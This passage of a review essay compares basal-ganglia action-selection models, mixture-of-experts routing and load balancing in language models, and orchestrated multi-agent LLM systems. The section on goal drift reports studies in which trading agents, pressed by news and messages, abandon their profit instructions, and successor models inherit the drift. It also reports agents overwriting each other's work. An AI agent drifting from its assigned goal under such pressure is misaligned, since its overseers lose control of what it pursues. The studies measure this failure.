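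### The basal ganglia as a learned selector

The 2001 basal ganglia circuit receives saliences as inputs, and learned values can supply them. W-learning fits the circuit most easily because each module sends one number. Q-decomposition needs a number from every module for every action, so ten modules and four actions require 40 numbers. The extra numbers let the arbiter find compromises that a selector with one salience per channel cannot find.

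However, a selector that compares one bid per module would not get stuck in the three-armed maze. Staying at the center is not the best action for any module, so it is never a candidate. The three W-values are equal at first, and noise has to break the tie. After one step into the left arm, the left module would lose 0.21 by turning back, in units of 0.9^d, while each of the others would lose 0.17 by going on. The left module therefore keeps control, and its lead grows as the agent approaches the goal. The modules' value estimates are still too high, but the selector doesn't add up their errors.

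A fixed deliberation cost helps the current option persist, much as the thalamic loop does for actions in the extended basal ganglia model. Ammoura and colleagues' learned cost, by contrast, is largest when the current option is far ahead and shrinks to zero as the lead narrows, so it does the least to prevent dithering when dithering is most likely.

If modules in the brain learn from the joint policy, they need a signal showing which action was selected. The thalamic loop could carry this signal back to the cortex, although the models described earlier use the loop only to sustain the current action. *A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum* describes a model that instead learns by identifying which situation the agent is in. In its test, a goal moved between two corners of a grid every 150 episodes. The model learned separate values for the two situations and switched between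 them when the goal moved. Only one goal was present at a time, so the test didn't require the model to choose between competing needs.

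## Mixture-of-experts routers

A mixture of experts also learns how to choose among its modules, which are small neural networks called experts. The arbiter is called a gate or router. The experts all learn from one shared error instead of separate rewards. Many large language models use this design, and their routers pick a different set of experts for nearly every word. These models write coherent text despite switching so often, whereas an animal that switched that often between distant food and water would starve.

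### Adaptive local experts

When one network learns several subtasks, training on one disturbs what it has learned about the others. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) divided the work among several expert networks without specifying the subtasks in advance. Every expert receives the same input and produces its own output. A gate, which usually receives that input too, gives expert i a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.

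Earlier systems of this kind learned from the error of the blended output:

E = (d − Σpᵢoᵢ)²

where d is the desired output and oᵢ is the output of expert i. Suppose the desired output is 0.5 and two experts with equal shares produce 0.2 and 0.8. The blend is exactly right, so training changes nothing, although both experts are wrong. Each expert only has to correct what the others leave over, so this error tends to spread every case over many experts.

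Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the shares as the gate's chances of picking each expert, and scored every expert on its own:

E = Σpᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

The error in the example is now 0.09, and an expert can reduce its part of that error only by producing the whole answer itself. On each case, training also raises the share of any expert that does better than the weighted average and lowers the share of any that does worse.

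This version has a weakness early in training. If two experts have equal shares and miss the target by 1 and 3, the worse one changes three times as fast, because its error is larger. Jacobs and colleagues got better results with

E = −log Σpᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)²/2)

which also weights each expert's correction by how well it did compared with the others. The weights in this example are 98% and 2%, so the better expert changes 18 times as fast. It improves on cases of this kind and receives more of them, while the other expert remains available for different cases. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, report that after training the gate nearly always gives one expert a share close to 1. The result is winner-take-all selection that comes from training instead of inhibitory wiring.

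Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers correctly, although each expert could draw only a single straight boundary. Ordinary networks did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. The trained mixtures used only two or three of their experts, and different experts handled different pairs of similar vowels.

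The gate can also use information that the experts lack. In a ten-vowel experiment by Nowlan and Hinton, the experts received only sound frequencies and the gate received only the speaker's identity. The gate sent 84% of the men to one expert and 87% of the children to another, although its input did not indicate which speakers were men or children. The mixture misclassified 4.6% of the vowels, compared with 6.2% for a single network that had both kinds of information.

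### One token through a sparse layer

The 1991 system ran every expert on every case, so adding experts made it slower. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only the few experts with the highest scores. In one comparison, their largest language model had 4,096 experts but used four at a time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of a model with four experts and about the same amount of computation.

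In today's transformers, the usual design for language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has a running state, a long list of numbers that the layers read and add to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. In an expert layer, the router scores every expert from the token's state and picks the k highest. In the notation of Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, the result is

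y = x + ΣgᵢEᵢ(x)

where x is the state before the layer, y is the state after it, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. The sum covers only the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. To keep the example short, the state has only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.57 | (0.7, 0) |
| B | 0.60 | 0.43 | (0, 1.4) |
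| C | 0.50 | – | does not run |
| D | 0.10 | – | does not run |

Each weight is the expert's score divided by the sum of the two winning scores, so A's weight is 0.80/1.40. The weighted outputs add 0.4 to the first number and 0.6 to the second, so the new state is (1.4, 1.1). The router therefore uses saliences both to exclude C and D completely, as in winner-take-all selection, and to blend A with B.

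The layers of current models are much larger. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that in Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the state has 7,168 numbers and the router picks 16 of 896 experts. Two more experts run on every token without competing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for each token, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026).

### Routing collapse

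An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Shazeer and colleagues found that their gate tended to settle on the same few experts, because those experts trained faster and the gate then selected them even more often. This lock-in, which researchers call routing collapse, develops during training. It resembles what happens when an agent abandons a learned option after two unlucky tries.

The 1991 mixtures also left most experts idle. Nowlan and Hinton considered this an advantage because dropping unneeded experts helped the mixture generalize. But in a model with hundreds of experts spread over many chips, idle experts waste memory and busy ones delay the rest.

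Shazeer and colleagues' first remedy was to add random noise to the scores before picking the winners. If one expert's score is 0.1 higher than another's and the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower-scoring expert wins 24% of the time and gets some training. But if the gap has already grown to 1, the same noise practically never reverses it. They therefore added two penalties to the training error, one for uneven total weights across experts and one for uneven numbers of tokens.

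Google's GShard and Switch Transformer used a simpler penalty. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form as

L = nΣfᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, L is 1 when the load is even. It rises to 2.08 if one expert has 70% of both quantities and the others have 10% each, and to 4 if one expert has everything. Training multiplies L by a chosen strength and adds it to the prediction error. A strong penalty can make the model worse, because it pushes tokens away from an expert that suits them. For example, a batch that consists mostly of computer code would count against sending code to the experts that handle it best.

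In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores for it, instead of each token picking its experts. With eight tokens, four experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes four tokens. This gives every expert the same load, but one token may get all four experts and another none. Li explains that this method did not replace the usual one in models that write text from left to right because an expert can't pick the best tokens from a whole text when most of them don't exist yet. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that refine all positions of a text together, which avoids this problem.

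The most common remedy now, described in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is to give each expert a bias. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when choosing which experts to run, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, an expert's bias goes down by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and up by that amount if it was underloaded. If expert C in the example has been underused and its bias has reached 0.15, its total of 0.65 exceeds B's 0.60. The layer then runs A and C, weighting their outputs by 0.62 and 0.38 based on their original scores.

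The bias resembles Grossberg's remedy for lock-in, in which a winner's links weaken with use. But it responds to use over a whole batch of texts, so it doesn't make experts take turns within one text. The bias also changes what the salience means. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the bias tracks how often the router picks an expert, not how accurate the expert is.

### What current models use

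Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, compares the methods of recent open-weight models:

| Model | Balancing method |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Bias adjustment and a balancing loss |
| GLM-5.3 | Bias adjustment and a balancing loss |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Bias adjustment |
| Kimi K3 | Bias calculated from the scores |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Balancing loss |

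Kimi K3's developers found that a bias adjusted in fixed steps adapts slowly or oscillates. At a typical step of 0.001, two biases can move apart by at most 0.002 per training step, so cancelling a lead of 0.1 takes at least 50 steps. Kimi K3 instead uses quantile balancing. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this method, which calculates an expert's bias from how far each token's score for that expert lay from the cutoff for being chosen. An even load in Kimi K3 would give each expert 16/896 of the tokens, or about 1.8%, so the bias has to put roughly that fraction of the tokens above the cutoff.

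Experts do not compete in the first few expert layers of DeepSeek-V4. A fixed formula assigns them by the token's identity, so the same token always gets the same experts (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Balancing still fails at times. Hernanz reports that the busiest expert in one layer of MiMo-V2.6 reached 16 times its fair share during reinforcement learning, after which the developers froze the router. In the first expert layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert's load grew from 4.8 to about 12 times its fair share during training. Hernanz's experiments with two small models suggest one possible cause. When Muon, a popular training method, updated the rest of the network, the inputs to the first router shared a large common component, so the router favored the same experts for every token. Subtracting the average input removed the overload and barely changed prediction error.

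### A new set at almost every token

Balancing evens out the use of experts over many texts but doesn't control how often they change within one. Zeyu Shen and Peter Henderson measured these changes in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They had three models write 256 tokens in response to each of 1,000 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code and conversation. Averaged over the layers, the set of chosen experts changed at 94% to 95% of tokens in gpt-oss-20b, 98% to 99% in gpt-oss-120b and 100%, after rounding, in Qwen3-Next-80B.

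This count is strict, because replacing one expert counts as much as replacing all of them. Even so, two neighboring tokens in gpt-oss-20b get the same four experts out of 32 about once in 20 times. If the experts were chosen at random, this would happen about once in 36,000 times.

Switching between experts takes no extra time when they are all in fast memory, just as an animal loses little time switching between food and water that are side by side. If the model is too large to fit, some experts have to be loaded from slower memory, which takes time. Shen and Henderson therefore added a controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b that chooses which 16 or 8 of the layer's 32 experts the router may use, and when to replace that set. They trained it using option-critic with a deliberation cost, a penalty for ending an option, and rewarded the model for choosing the same words as the original model.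 Keeping only 16 experts per layer in fast memory would save 37% of the memory, and keeping 8 would save 55%.

The table shows accuracy on 200 questions each from MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and MMMLU (general knowledge in several languages). The controller's results are for the lowest of three penalties, 0.02. For the original model, switching is how often it would have had to replace a set of 16 or 8 experts to use the ones it selected.

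| Experts allowed | Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, controller | Switching, original | Switching, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MATH | 71.5% | 64.0% | 58.6% | 4.1% |
| 16 | MMLU | 79.5% | 72.5% | 57.1% | 4.2% |
| 16 | MMMLU | 67.5% | 59.5% | 54.5% | 4.2% |
| 8 | MATH | 71.5% | 27.5% | 79.0% | 9.2% |
| 8 | MMLU | 79.5% | 48.5% | 77.4% | 8.5% |
| 8 | MMMLU | 67.5% | 39.0% | 75.5% | 9.0% |

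When a layer was allowed 16 experts, it kept the same set for about 24 tokens on average, and accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points. With eight experts, the model lost most of its ability in mathematics. The exact losses are uncertain because most of these scores have margins of error of 6 or 7 points and each setting had only one training run.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from having fewer experts rather than from keeping the same ones longer. When Shen and Henderson permanently removed all but the 16 most used experts in each layer, accuracy on MATH dropped to 53.5%. Accuracy with the controller was 64.0%, which suggests that occasional switching recovers much of the loss, although the extra training the model received along with its controller may also have helped. Doubling the switching penalty to 0.04 cut switching to 1.2% and accuracy to 55.0%, about the same accuracy as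 with a permanent set.

With the controller, the router still picks four of the 16 allowed experts for each token. The controller therefore makes the set of experts in memory more stable, but the experts that run can still change from token to token.

### Why the text stays coherent

An obvious explanation is that the experts don't pursue rival goals, since training adjusts all of them to reduce the same prediction error. No expert has a need that grows while another runs, the way an animal's thirst grows while it eats. If the layer in the example runs C instead of B, B has nothing to make up later.

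However, a shared goal isn't enough to prevent dithering. A robot with a single destination can still keep switching between going left and going right around an obstacle, and never get past it. A language model could likewise start a sentence that leads to one conclusion and switch to another partway through.

The model's persistence comes from its running state and the text, not from the router. Each expert adds its output to the state, and the next layer continues from the sum, whichever experts produced it. At each new token, attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The router has no separate record of its last choice, but its input depends on the whole text so far. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, stayed on course in a similar way.

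An expert also finishes its job within one layer and one token, so switching experts leaves no work unfinished. Similarly, the legs of Genghis, Brooks's walking robot, lifted in turn while the robot kept heading the same way. Li notes that experts often specialize in a token's form, grammar or position rather than a subject such as mathematics. Neighboring words usually differ in these respects, so a router that matched tokens to experts well would switch often.

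Some evidence suggests that large changes in routing can leave behavior almost unchanged. Kimi-VL, a model that processes images and text, has 144 experts that appear to handle only images. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that removing the balancing biases reduced that number to 53, while the model's test results changed by no more than 5 points, within the noise. Most of these apparent specialists were therefore a product of load balancing. With the biases removed, switching off every expert at the image positions lowered Kimi-VL's results by only 3.8 points, so the rest of the network had provided most of the information the model needed.

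But the same intervention lowered the score of another model, Gemma-4, by 25.5 points. When Shen and Henderson allowed gpt-oss-20b a random set of 16 experts at each token, its accuracy on MATH fell to 15%. Experts are not interchangeable, so a shared state keeps the text coherent only if the router sends each token to suitable ones. A direct test of the explanation would vary the rate of switching while keeping the experts equally suitable, and none of these experiments does that.

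### Robot policies that route once per movement

In a robot, an expert can control a whole stretch of movement, which makes it more like a controller for feeding or escape. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) added 16 experts to robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The router chooses an expert once for each "action chunk", a short series of movements, and uses the same expert in every layer. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) also uses one router for all layers, which chooses based on what the robot observes.

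Training on demonstrations, without labels for the steps of a task, produced experts that specialized in recognizable phases of movement. One carried an object to its destination, another let go and raised the gripper, and a third approached and grasped objects with thin handles. The first two each accounted for 35% to 45% of the choices in five tasks. Six of the 16 experts were largely unused, despite a loss term meant to balance their use. The division into experts made the policy's behavior easier to interpret, but the policy did about as well as one without experts.

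Chunk length, like the minimum run time in a behavior tree, prevents switching in the middle of a movement but doesn't ensure that the sequence of movements advances the task. In one failed task, the robot moved toward a cup, tried to grasp it, moved it and let go, cycling through the same two experts more than five times. The Khepera robot had similarly repeated its pickup movement when all its saliences were high, and neither robot had an effective check on progress.

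Shah and colleagues then chose experts by hand for some chunks. After the gripper had moved past an object, reselecting the grasping expert led to a successful grasp, so the robot already had the skill it needed but had selected the wrong expert. They give few examples, though, and they also found that experts sometimes do things unrelated to their usual phase. All the experts serve a single instruction, so an experiment on rival goals would have to give the robot two goals, such as delivering the cup and keeping its battery charged.

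### Comparison with the basal ganglia

A router and the basal ganglia model both separate the choice of a module from the module's work. Anatomy gives some support to this division in the brain. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* cites counts of about 111 million neurons in the human striatum but only 160,000 in the internal pallidum and a similar number in the other output nucleus, or roughly 350 striatal neurons for each output neuron. The output neurons are probably too few to carry the details of an action, but enough to signal when one may begin. Similarly, a router's few weights determine which experts contribute and how much, while the experts supply the content.

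Most of the other details differ:

| | Router | Basal ganglia model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the saliences | The router calculates them from the token's state | The competing systems send them |
| Losing modules | Do not run | Stay active, but cannot reach the muscles |
| Number of winners | Fixed in advance | Usually one, sometimes none or several |
| Persistence | None in the router | Feedback through the thalamus |
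| Balancing | Pushes toward equal use | None |

Some newer designs narrow these gaps. In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the experts activate themselves without a central router. Each expert's salience therefore comes from the expert itself, which is closer to the brain model, but the design lacks that model's central switch. LongCat-Flash, which Li describes, includes "experts" that do nothing, so the model can use less computation on easy tokens. Routing a token to one of these experts is the nearest equivalent to selecting no action.

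The difference in balancing is harder to remove because the modules serve different purposes. An animal's escape controller should be idle on most days, and a selector that gave it as much time as feeding would be useless. Language models need to spread work across experts because idle experts don't learn and overloaded chips cause delays. A router also doesn't need to protect one expert's work from interruption by another.

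Several papers treat the resemblance as established. In *HIPPD*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a gate that picks one specialist to infer personality types from social media posts. They write that this mechanism "closely mirrors the action selection dynamics of the biological basal ganglia" and cite Redgrave and colleagues. Their evidence is that the program classifies posts better than earlier programs, which is not evidence about how the brain works. They also treat the specialists as part of the basal ganglia, whereas Redgrave and colleagues place most of the competing systems elsewhere and describe the basal ganglia as the switch that selects among them.

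Other researchers match the architecture to different parts of the brain. According to *Reversal Learning in Humans and Gerbils*, the neuroscientist Ann Graybiel suggested that the striatum may contain the experts, with dopamine adjusting them. *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals* uses the 1991 architecture to explain changes in the brains of people who lost their sight early in life. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes a router modelled on how the brain allocates work among cortical areas. The paper's experiment tests whether grouping a language model's features makes them more stable, but it does not test the router. Because the architecture fits so many parts of the brain, its fit to any one of them is weak evidence that the part works this way. A stronger case would need a prediction that distinguishes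 a router from other selectors, such as what happens to the modules that are not selected.

An older line of models ties gating more closely to what an animal experiences. In MOSAIC, which Daniel Wolpert, Mitsuo Kawato and their colleagues developed from the late 1990s, each controller is paired with a predictor of the movement's result. Someone lifting a carton may have one pair for full cartons and another for empty ones. If the carton rises faster than the "full" predictor predicted, control shifts toward the "empty" pair. Each pair's share of control, called its "responsibility", depends on its prediction error in the same way as the weights in Jacobs and colleagues' third error function. With prediction errors of 1 and 3, the shares are again 98% and 2%.

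Wolpert and Kawato linked this scheme mainly to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. *A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum* applies a similar idea to the basal ganglia. Its model also calculates a responsibility for each module, based on how that module represents the current state, and interneurons in the striatum use these responsibilities to choose a module. In both models, the selector identifies which situation the animal is in, but that doesn't determine whether the animal should eat or drink first.

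## Language-model agents under an orchestrator

An orchestrator is a complete language model that directs other models, whereas the routers inside a language model choose between parts of one network. The orchestrator divides a task into subtasks, assigns them to agents, reads the results and chooses the next step. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. On each pass, it reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, picks an action such as a web search, and adds the action and its result to the record.

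### One task from start to finish

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents researched a company merger. A single agent searched the news, looked through company filings to US regulators, and spent its remaining turns going through sources one at a time. In the orchestrated version, one agent covered regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the companies' operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

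Selection happens at two levels. The orchestrator chooses the subtasks and assigns them to agents, and each agent chooses which tool to use next. The agents can all search at once, so they compete mainly when they report their findings. Suppose the news agent finds that regulators have approved the merger, while the filings agent finds that the approval has conditions. The orchestrator then has to decide what goes into the final report or send an agent back to check.

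Interrupting the agents is harder. The orchestrator works in rounds, and its agents take several turns in each. If the orchestrator reads their results only at the end, an agent that learns early in the round that the companies have called off the merger can't stop the other two.

Each agent persists with its subtask because the assignment is in its record, which it rereads before every action. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record outgrows the window, the system drops part of the record. If that part contains the assignment, the agent loses its goal.

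### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team about the same total budget of reasoning tokens as a single agent, 4,800 per attempt on average. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models:

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrated team | Team without a leader |
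|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a terminal, orchestration lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. Across all six sets, single agents averaged 45.5% and orchestrated teams 44.0%.

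The Minecraft tasks show how dividing work among agents can waste part of their budget. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work, and it had only part of the budget. Financial analysis is easier to divide because agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately.

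Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to worsen performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. Teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on, and this is the result that holds in their strictest test.

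They also report that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents never communicated and by 4.4 under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much a central planner delegates and likewise found no setting that was best in every domain.

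### Claims in the routing literature

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing among network experts, whole models and agents. Among the studies of language-model orchestrators that reported on quality, 83% claimed an improvement over their own baseline.

However, Mai and colleagues judged that 48% of the comparisons involving agents had a high risk of bias. The share was 64% for orchestrators, compared with 38% in the whole review. Common reasons were that the new method had a larger budget or better models than its baseline, or that the paper left out the costs. If a team makes five times as many model calls as a single agent and does better, the gain may come from the extra calls. A fair test would give the single agent five attempts, or give the same team a different rule for assigning work. Only 25% of the empirical studies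 reported how much results varied between runs.

A claim with a high risk of bias can still be true, but the risk makes the 83% weak evidence of how often orchestration helps. Kim and colleagues' test is more informative because they fixed the budget, and the average benefit then disappeared.

The review's descriptive findings are firmer. Discrete selection, in which the router picks some options and leaves out the rest, appears in 70% of studies of experts inside a network, 83% of studies of choosing a model for each query, and 91% of studies of assigning work to agents. One likely reason for the increase is that agents' outputs, such as two edits to the same file, can't be averaged the way experts' numerical outputs can.

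Of the agent studies, 46% describe error propagation, in which one agent's mistake spreads to later steps, compared with 11% of the studies on choosing models and 2% of those on experts inside a network. These percentages don't measure how often errors spread, and agreement between independent readings of the same papers was only moderate for this category.

### Assigned and self-chosen work

Assigning jobs centrally can prevent agents from interfering with one another. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one experiment the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own jobs and messaged each other.

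| Median | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.6 s | 1.4 s |

The self-organized teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work, and started jobs before finishing the prerequisites. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything, the closest they came to dithering. Their one advantage was that fast agents could pick up jobs that a slow one hadn't finished.

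This comparison makes central control look better than it is, because the researchers worked out the assignments themselves. A real orchestrator would use tokens to plan and would sometimes plan badly.

Even perfect coordination has a limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 0.9, and at most 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. On the jobs with a p of 0.2, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, and finished 1.13 times as fast.

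Central planners can also react slowly to change. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robot teams without a leader outperformed centrally planned teams in changing surroundings, where the central planner was more likely to act on outdated information. Both designs used GPT-4o, but the leaderless one used more tokens, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The problems ranged from medicine to programming, and the agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers also examined 500 debates that reached the right answer:

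| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Failure to correct a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persisting with a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but agents in the failed debates usually didn't correct their mistakes. This resembles lock-in more than dithering. Putting the agents in a hierarchy made them switch back and forth between answers less often, but it didn't reduce failures overall. Giving agents better information by letting them retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

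The size of the gap in the table is uncertain. A language model labeled the failed debates from summaries of what had gone wrong, but labeled the successful ones without information about their outcomes. That could have biased it toward finding problems in the failed debates, although it found no more reasoning errors in them than in the successful ones.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarizes an older taxonomy of failures, which covers more than 1,600 runs of seven agent frameworks. The taxonomy groups 14 kinds of failure under system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

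### Goal drift

An agent can also depart from its goal over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a test that measures it over more than 100,000 tokens, and found some drift in every agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent trades stocks, and its standing instructions tell it to maximize profit. News and messages then press it to reduce emissions instead, which it can do only by giving up profit. The measure is

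drift = 0.5 − 0.5(G − M)/B

where G is the money invested in line with the goal, M is the money invested against it, and B is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in the others has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed close to zero drift. Menon and colleagues then let the other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning seemed to recognize the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The takeover resembles an orchestrator passing a half-finished task and its full history to another agent.

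In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal after 15 steps from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Each setting had only ten runs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that pursues the wrong goal fails in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, measured how much of models' error is consistent. They gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

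error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

In the programming tasks, a result is a list of tests that the agent's code passes (1) or fails (0). Suppose there are two tests:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
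| Always passes the first test and fails the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Fails each test a tenth of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The most reliable agent has the highest incoherence because its few errors are random, so a high value means that an agent's errors are random, not that they are frequent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and other tasks. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer and shorter attempts at the same task had similar success rates, but variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, so neither harder tasks nor rarer errors can fully explain the pattern. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share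 of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones, but this was not true on the hardest questions.

Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. With four attempts, the variance of the second agent in the table falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and its incoherence from 50% to 20%. An orchestrator can average answers this way, but it can't average irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

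Error-incoherence compares the results of separate attempts, so it doesn't measure dithering within a single attempt. An agent would count as consistent if it dithered in the same way every time and never finished, and as incoherent if it steadily followed a different wrong plan each time. The study therefore doesn't show that agents switch between goals more often in longer runs.

### A learned router with memory

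The component that assigns work can be much smaller than a language model. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, trained a router that runs one agent at a time and keeps a selective memory of their work. At each step, it makes these decisions:

1. It picks a role, such as critic or debugger, from a list of 26.
2. It picks one of five language models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters.
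3. It chooses which stored steps the agent should read.
4. After the agent has responded, it decides whether to store the new step.
5. It decides whether to stop, with a limit of six steps.

A language model then writes the final answer from the stored steps. The router learned to make all five decisions from a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for the models it used.

The decision to store a step depends on

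ω = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest stored step

where λ is a learned weight. The router stores the step with probability 1/(1 + e^−ω). With λ at 0.5, a step with a relevance of 0.8 has a 49% chance if it nearly repeats a stored one (similarity 0.9) and a 59% chance if it is mostly new (0.1). Relevance and similarity both range from −1 to 1, so by this formula the chance is always between 27% and 73%. The gate shifts the odds but is never close to certain.

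On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with large numbers, Rajib and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full router | 70.6% | 0.59 |
| Every agent reads the full history | 70.3% | 0.99 |
| Always runs six steps | 70.1% | 0.84 |
| Random roles | 68.4% | 0.40 |
| Stores every step | 66.7% | 0.62 |
| Random models | 56.5% | 0.56 |

The choice of model mattered most, although the comparison was with random choice, which is easy to beat. The selective memory cut costs by 40% compared with passing on the full history, but hardly changed accuracy. Across five benchmarks, the router averaged 77.7%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing system. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to balance accuracy against cost, but with a language model as the controller.

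Rajib and colleagues' router does not favor the role that has just acted, and its memory gate works against repetition, so any persistence has to come from what the memory contains. The router also explicitly checks progress when deciding whether to stop. But each task was a single question with a known answer, so the tests didn't require the router to divide time between goals.

### Reading proposals instead of comparing saliences

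The basal ganglia model receives only a number for each action, whereas an orchestrator reads the proposals themselves. It can detect that two of them are compatible, that one rests on a mistake, or that a finished subtask has made another unnecessary. It doesn't need to score proposals on a common scale, but without one, nothing ensures that it weighs them consistently. Pitre and colleagues point out that a weak claim can become dominant just because agents repeat it. Rajib and colleagues' router is closer to the basal ganglia because it picks roles and models by comparing scores.

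Text also allows errors that can't occur with a single number. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a classification of handoff failures between agents that includes missing data and references whose meaning changes during the handoff.

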